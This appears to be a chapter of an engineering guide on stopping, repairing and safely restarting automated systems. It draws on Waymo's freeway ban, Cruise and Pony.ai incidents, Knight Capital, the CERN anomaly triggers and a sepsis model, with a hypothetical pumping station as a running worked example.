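A company can also withdraw its cars from the roads where they cause trouble and keep them running elsewhere. Waymo did this twice in 2026. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that it first paused freeway driving in May, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and resumed in late July. The federal regulator cited 13 such cases in April and May alone, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Before resuming, Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June to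 correct their software.

After the correction, three Waymo cars still entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but its cars continued to run on city streets. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

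By the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over closed-lane incidents. The recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the remedy for now is to disable freeway driving. *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (Planetizen, 2026) reports that the cars were still off the freeways on 30 November. Before they return, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has set no date for their return.

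A partial withdrawal works well when the problem is confined to one setting. There is more reason to keep an unreliable system off freeways because stopping is harder there, and a car that halts in its lane may have traffic approaching at 30 m/s. But city streets also have roadworks and police officers, so if the fault is in how the software recognises closures, withdrawing from freeways reduces the danger without removing it. None of these accounts identifies the faulty component.

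### When the remote link is down

A remote stop command needs a working connection, and the event that makes a stop necessary may also break the connection. Before Waymo explained what happened during the blackout, experts told Axios they suspected a loss of mobile phone service. Waymo instead blamed the backlog, but Smith points out that the cars could not have received any help if all wireless communication had failed.

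Engineers can avoid depending on a stop command by making the machine run only while it keeps receiving permission. Suppose a control room sends the warehouse cart a permission message every 0.1 seconds, and 1 per cent of the messages get lost at random. If the cart stopped after two missing messages in a row, it would stop unnecessarily about 86 times a day. With three, this would happen about 0.9 times a day, and with four, about once in four months. Each additional missing message the cart waits for lets it travel 0.2 metres further before it reacts.

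Real losses come in clusters, so a timeout of four missing messages can work less well than it appears to. If a steel rack blocks the radio for a full second whenever the cart passes behind it, the cart will stop there every time. Engineers should record the gaps on site before they choose the timeout.

The machine's response to a timeout matters as much as the timeout's length. The cart can brake. The pumping station should keep pumping under the control of its float switch if the radio link fails, because stopping could flood the building. A driverless car could continue to the nearest place where it can park, using only its own sensors. It should do the same if the link works but the people at the other end are too busy to answer within a set time.

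### Who can order a stop

During the blackout, dispatchers could see what was wrong but had no direct way to move the cars. California adopted rules in April 2026 to address this. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an area closed to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car and bring it to a controlled stop.

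These rules would have helped with the 53-minute call, but they may be hard to meet on the worst days, because a car stuck behind a stalled car can't leave an area in two minutes, no matter who orders it to.

Under the old rules, the DMV, which regulates driverless cars, could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. It can now also restrict the number of cars, the area, the type of road or the hours of operation, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. It can still revoke a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk or an "imminent hazard", according to Inside Global Tech. Police officers can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but the notice carries no specified penalty, according to the California State Assembly's paper.

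At a small site, the company should agree in writing, before anything goes wrong, who may stop the system. The operator on night duty at the pumping station needs permission to mute the alerts or put the pump under float-switch control without waking a manager. Switching off the pump could reasonably require a second opinion if there is time for one. Anyone standing next to a thrashing robot should always be allowed to stop it without asking.

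### The cost of stopping too readily

A monitor that stops a machine unnecessarily can cause an accident. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to a California State Assembly paper, a diagnostic function had flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location and shut down the automated driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 37.5 metres in that time. The check turned off the controller without transferring steering to anything else. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles.

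Even very rare false stops add up in a fleet. A car that checks itself ten times a second for ten hours a day makes 360,000 checks a day. If each check has a one in ten million chance of causing a false stop, a fleet of 1,000 such cars makes 36 unnecessary stops a day on average.

Sudden stops also endanger the people behind. Federal regulators investigated Cruise, a driverless-car company, over hard braking that had led to rear-end collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 after a recall. The Assembly's paper cites research in which 58 per cent of driverless-car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This doesn't prove that the cars braked too readily, because human drivers also run into cars that brake for good reasons. California now requires companies with testing permits to report hard braking on faster roads.

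A better-known Cruise stop went wrong in a different way on 2 October 2023, after a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and pulling out of the lane would usually be sensible after a minor side impact. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after allegations that the company had paused the video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human and no longer runs a taxi service.

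A fixed rule such as "always stop" or "always pull over" would fail in one of these two cases, because the Cruise car created a hazard by moving to the kerb and Waymo's cars created one by staying in their lane during the blackout. After a collision, a car has to establish that nobody is underneath or in front of it before it moves, and if it can't, a person has to check.

The evidence an operator needs before stopping should depend on what the stop costs. Suppose a faulty control network would do £20,000 of damage to the station's pump, and any stop would prevent it. If the probability of a fault is p, stopping is worthwhile when

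p × 20,000 > cost of stopping.

Handing over to the float switch costs perhaps £50 in electricity and staff time, so it is worth doing once p is above 0.25 per cent. Shutting the station and hiring tanker lorries to carry the water away costs £5,000, so it is worth doing only once p is above 25 per cent. The operator can therefore hand over to the float switch at the first suspicion, and shut the station only after tests have ruled out some harmless causes. When people could get hurt, the threshold should be much lower, and money may be the wrong way to set it.

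### What the law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to ignore or override the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". A button that only cuts the power may therefore not meet this requirement. The maker of a balancing robot or a drainage pump has to work out what a safe state is for that machine.

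The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and its introduction gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. The network at the pumping station could therefore fall under Article 14 if the station supplies drinking water and depends on the network for safety. A network that only helps to schedule maintenance probably would not. The EU regulates driverless cars mostly under its separate rules for vehicles. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A night operator who needs a manager's approval to press the stop button would hardly have the necessary authority.

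The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Operators should check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

California's rules for cars are more detailed. A manufacturer must describe how its vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it comes to a controlled stop if a failure prevents that. Companies must also report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a human driver to move it, including how long it was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Before this requirement, the DMV learned of such cases from social media and the news.

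The guidance for industrial plants from CISA and its partners is advice, not law. It ends by recommending human involvement in decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. The guidance also states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. A language model that writes the station's shift log should therefore have no influence on whether the pump runs.

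CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. This loss isn't visible, whereas a float switch still works as well as it did at its last test. The guidance recommends writing procedures for interventions and training staff to check the AI's output with other instruments or their own senses. At the pumping station, the company could have its technicians run the pump manually for an hour every few months, with the network's output muted.

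## Maintenance and return to service

Once a fallback has taken over, engineers have time to choose a repair. The right repair depends on the cause, and each repair brings a new risk.

| Repair | Causes it addresses | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A faulty release of the software or weights | Old bugs return, or the old version no longer fits the data feed |
| Software patch | A bug or wrong setting | New bugs, or a machine that misses the update |
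| Sensor recalibration | Drift, offset or changed gain | Correct readings that no longer match the training data |
| New alarm threshold | A harmless, lasting change in the scores | Genuine faults that stay below the threshold |
| Retraining | A lasting change in the machine or its surroundings | A network that treats a fault as normal |

None of these helps with a defective chip, which a technician has to replace.

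A rollback is often the quickest repair, because engineers only need to know that a release introduced the fault. But they have to reverse everything that changed together. Suppose an update at the pumping station switched the temperature feed to Fahrenheit and gave the neural network new scaling constants to match. If the engineers restore the network's old software but leave the feed in Fahrenheit, the network will treat 68 °F as 68 °C, and the rollback will cause erratic output.

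A patch can fail by reaching only some of the machines. In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on its order servers in stages, but missed one of the eight. The code reused a flag that triggered an old, defective function still present on that server. On 1 August, the server sent orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded, according to the SEC findings quoted in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, the SEC reports. No neural network was involved, but a company that updates 17 pumping stations can miss one in the same way. Rolling back a patch can also be dangerous. While trying to stop the orders, Knight removed the new code from the other seven servers, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse, according to the SEC's 2013 order.

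A threshold raised for a temporary condition can make wear harder to notice after the condition ends. If the engineers raise the station's threshold from 3.72 to 4.72 during a cold spell and the scores return to their old level in spring, a healthy pump causes one false alarm in about ten days. Wear that adds 1 to every score then causes nine alerts a day, compared with 283 at the old threshold. The operator used to expect nine a day from a healthy pump.

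Retraining suits a lasting change, such as a new pump. Somebody must inspect the pump before the engineers label its recent readings as healthy, in case a bearing is wearing out. Retraining also changes the correct scores for stored test windows, so the engineers need new answers for their known-answer tests.

### Why a restart can leave the cause in place

A restart reloads the weights, clears the recurrent state, empties queues and frees memory. Any of these can end erratic output for a while. Suppose the station's program fails to release 2 kilobytes of memory after each window. It loses

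86,400 × 2 kB ≈ 173 MB a day,

so a computer with 4 GB free runs out after about 23 days. Shortly before that, the program may slow down and process its readings late. A restart ends the problem for another 23 days.

Roughly equal times between each restart and the next failure suggest that something is accumulating, while irregular times suggest a random trigger.

Installing a patch usually involves a restart, so a week without faults afterwards could be due to either the patch or the restart. If several stations have the same fault, the company can restart some of them without the patch and compare them with the patched ones.

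### Faults caused by maintenance

A replacement sensor may have a different offset as well as a different gain. If the pump's vibration has an RMS value of 0.05 g and the new accelerometer adds a constant 0.03 g, the measured RMS value becomes

√(0.05² + 0.03²) = 0.058 g,

which looks like 17 per cent more vibration. Subtracting the average of each window before computing the RMS value removes this error.

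Even a correct recalibration can cause thousands of false alarms a day. Suppose the accelerometer had already lost 20 per cent of its sensitivity when the engineers recorded the training data, and that the anomaly score is the RMS value. In arbitrary units, healthy windows averaged 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the engineers set the threshold at 1.372. Recalibration multiplies every reading by 1.25, so the average becomes 1.25 and the standard deviation 0.125. About 16 per cent of healthy windows now exceed the threshold, which causes 14,200 false alarms a day, or one every six seconds. To prevent this, the engineers can multiply the corrected readings by 0.8 before they reach the network, or correct the stored training data and retrain.

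An empty buffer distorts the network's input only until it fills with real readings. Suppose the network also receives the average room temperature over the past hour, and the program starts with this buffer full of zeros. In a room at 20 °C, the average is 5 °C after 15 minutes and 10 °C after half an hour. The scaled input climbs from −4 to 0 over the first hour, as if the room were warming up from freezing.

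A cleared recurrent state also needs time to settle. With a gain of 0.998 and one step a second, the state takes about 38 minutes to come within 1 per cent of its final value. Until then the score may be too low, and a pump damaged during the maintenance could look healthy.

Hospitals have a similar problem with new patients. Epic advises them to discard the current sepsis model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary so much. In their 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, because the patients met the sepsis criteria before they had a usable score. Discarding early output is sensible, but the patient or pump needs other monitoring in the meantime.

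### A restart sequence

For the pumping station, a safe order would be:

1. Keep the network's output muted and the fallback in charge.
2. Check every replaced or recalibrated sensor against a reference, such as gravity or a second thermometer, and convert its readings to the scale used in training.
3. Compare the versions and checksums on every machine with the list of what should be there.
4. Run the known-answer tests, starting from the raw readings.
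5. Start the network on live data and ignore its output until the buffers are full and the recurrent state has settled. With the figures above, this takes up to 98 minutes.
6. Compare the scores with those from earlier healthy periods with a similar load and similar weather.
7. Recreate the conditions in which the fault appeared.
8. Begin shadow running, then release the network in stages.

Engineers can shorten step 5 by feeding in the last two hours of recorded readings, which immediately fills the buffers and sets the recurrent state. But if those readings include the disturbance that caused the erratic output, the network may restart in the same bad state.

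Step 6 is necessary because a monitor that looks for changes cannot detect a fault that has been present since the restart. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) gives an example from ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN. In one run on the official list of good runs, all 2.35 million events examined carried an error flag from the same part of the detector. Because looking for changes within a run cannot reveal such a fault, the researchers also compared each run with the ten closest runs of the same year. In another run, this comparison revealed about half the usual number of muons (heavy relatives of the electron) per event. The public data could not show whether the cause was a detector fault or just different settings for choosing events. The station's engineers should therefore record the pump's settings along with the scores.

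### Shadow running at CERN

In shadow running, engineers record a network's output on live data but do not act on it. The CMS experiment, another detector at CERN, did this before using a neural network to help select which data to keep.

Protons collide in the CMS detector about 40 million times a second, too often to store everything, so a system called the trigger chooses which events to keep. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) explains that the first stage passes on about 100,000 events a second, each within four microseconds, and a second stage reduces this to about 1,000. Nobody can recover a rejected event, and an error in the trigger can stop the detector from recording.

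The first network, AXOL1TL, scores how unusual each event is. Its inputs are the momentum and direction of ten jets (sprays of particles), four muons and four electrons or photons, plus the momentum that seems to be missing. During training, an encoder compressed these inputs into eight numbers, and a decoder approximately reconstructed the inputs from them. To save time, the original version used only the encoder in the trigger. Its anomaly score was the sum of the squares of the eight numbers, which the chip computed in 50 nanoseconds. The second, CICADA, is a small network that engineers trained to imitate the score of a larger one. Its input is an 18-by-14 grid of energy measurements.

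In 2023, the team loaded AXOL1TL into a test crate, a set of boards identical to those in the live trigger. The crate received the same live data, but its decisions had no effect on what CMS saved. Zipper (2023) reports that about every 20 seconds, software recorded how often the network's score exceeded each of four thresholds. It also recorded the rate of an ordinary trigger that selects single muons. If both rates rise together, the beam has probably changed, but if only the network's rate rises, the network or its inputs need investigation.

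The team also compared the crate's decisions with those of a software emulation on events that the live trigger had saved. At one threshold, the crate selected 742 events and the emulation 741. They disagreed on 19 events, but the totals differed by only one because most of the disagreements cancelled out. The disagreements clustered near the thresholds, which suggests rounding differences. A simulation of the circuit before installation had shown no disagreements. An operator should compare individual outputs as well as totals.

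Shadow running suits CMS particularly well because the trigger cannot change the collisions. For a robot's policy, it can reveal an absurd command but, like replay, cannot reveal an oscillation that develops through the feedback loop.

### Introducing and comparing versions

AXOL1TL entered the live trigger in May 2024 with five thresholds. *Anomaly Detection in the CMS L1 Trigger with AXOL1TL* (Quinnan, 2025) gives their target rates as 10, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 events a second. Some thresholds were only for monitoring. CMS stored reduced information for events above the 200-a-second threshold and fully processed those above the strictest one. CICADA joined in October, according to Quinnan (2024).

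The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that these controlled rates made it practical to use the networks in a live detector. The two networks selected more than four billion events in 2024, including almost 740 million that no other first-stage trigger would have kept. According to Vami's *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026), these extra events made up less than 1 per cent of the first stage's total rate.

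The network still needs monitoring after a successful shadow run. Its scores rise with pileup, the number of collisions at the same moment. Zipper (2024), in *Real-time Anomaly Detection in the CMS Experiment*, warns that high pileup can make the trigger rate spike and cause data loss. The CMS Collaboration says that changes in pileup or in the detector's response make continuous monitoring and periodic retraining necessary.

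In 2025, a fifth version of AXOL1TL replaced the fourth. It calculates the anomaly score from the reconstruction error, so the old thresholds no longer applied. The team compared the two versions on simulated signs of new physics at the same total rate, because a version that selects more events will usually include more of the interesting ones even if it is no better at identifying them. The fifth version was more efficient for most of the simulated signs, and a sixth is in development, according to Giacalone (2026) in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*. The fifth version also received a larger rate budget (*Real-Time Anomaly Detection in the CMS Level-1 Trigger with AXOL1TL*, 2025), so the number of events it selected in service would exaggerate the improvement.

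The pumping company's engineers could make the same kind of comparison by setting each version's threshold to give nine false alarms a day on the same healthy recordings, then counting how many recorded faults each version detects.

### How long to wait

Suppose a fault appears at random λ times a day on average and the repair has done nothing. The probability of T quiet days is then e<sup>−λT</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when

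T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

If the fault used to appear once a day on average, the engineers need three days without the fault appearing, or three weeks if it used to appear once a week. A fault that was still present would have only about a 5 per cent chance of not appearing for that long.

The probability that the fault is still there also depends on how likely the repair was to work, so it can differ from the 5 per cent. If the engineer gave the repair an even chance of working, the probability that the fault remains after three quiet days is about 5 per cent. If the repair was a guess with a 20 per cent chance of success, it is 17 per cent.

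The estimated rate may also be wrong. A fault that appears every two days on average could easily cause three failures in three days, and it has a 22 per cent chance of not appearing at all over the same length of time.

If a fault occurs only under rare conditions, a period without those conditions can't show that it has been repaired. For example, if the alarms came only when the pump room was below 5 °C, a July without alarms is no evidence of a repair. The engineers can test the software by replaying January's recordings, and the sensor by putting the thermometer in iced water. Neither test shows how the pump itself behaves in the cold, so they may have to keep the case open until winter.

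Some faults depend on events rather than time, as Tesla's false braking depended on cars waking from sleep. If an unrepaired fault occurs in 2 per cent of start-ups, the chance that it won't appear in 149 start-ups in a row is just under 5 per cent. A test computer that restarts every minute can complete 149 start-ups in two and a half hours, but a station that restarts once a month would need more than 12 years.

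### Retesting a sepsis model

According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using its 2022 sepsis model by August 2025, but nobody had yet published an independent test of it across several health systems. The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The 2022 model triggered the alerts, while the original model, which had caused the 2020 surge in alerts, kept calculating scores in the background so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

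The new version was better at all four health systems, with an AUROC of 82 to 92 per cent, compared with 65 to 84 per cent for the original. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the predictive value (the share of patients with alerts who had sepsis) was 13 to 26 per cent for the new version and 7 to 14 per cent for the original.

If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. By the published figures, about 50 patients a day at the University of Michigan had at least one alert, and about seven of them developed sepsis. In a simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the total, but it cannot make the remaining alerts more accurate.

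The study began only after the new version was sending alerts. Wong and colleagues write that silent testing of both models would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders, so the results may be too favourable. The researchers recommend that hospitals validate the model locally before using it. A hospital that already has the original could run the new version silently while the original continues to send alerts.

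### Staged release and criteria for stopping again

After shadow running, an operator can gradually let a network's decisions take effect. ATLAS did this with GELATO, its own anomaly-detection trigger. In April and early May 2025, the team monitored the first-stage network's rate without using its decisions. Cohen's *GELATO* describes the next steps as a rate of one event a second, then ten, then full capacity. In an early run, GELATO's rate rose slightly after 120 minutes, but the rates of two ordinary triggers also rose, so the team attributed the rise to the beam.

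Gonski and colleagues reported a plan to reach full capacity in 2026. At a May 2026 conference, Giacalone reported rates of 1 event per second in the first stage and 0.1 per second in the second stage, compared with targets of 500 and 10. A stage can therefore last much longer than planned, so operators should have a fallback that can run for that long.

The pumping company could start with one station, continue with five and then release the network at all 17. If a remaining fault would appear at each station once every ten days on average, the company needs 30 station-days without erratic output to reach the 5 per cent level. That takes 30 days at one station, six days at five and less than two days at all 17. Starting with one station is slow, but it limits the damage if the repair has failed. The group of five should include stations in different valleys, so that local weather does not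 hide a fault or look like one.

The engineers should write down the criteria for stopping again before the release, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running. The station expects 8.64 false alarms a day. If they occur independently, a day with 20 or more would happen by chance only about once in four years, and a day with none about once in 15 years. Either would be a good reason to mute the network and return to the fallback. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so the engineers should check these limits against recorded healthy data.

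Somebody also has to receive the warning and know what to do with it. On the morning of Knight Capital's failure, before the markets opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying an error. According to the SEC, Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and did not act on them that day. At the pumping station, the daily count should go to the night operator, who already has permission to mute the network.
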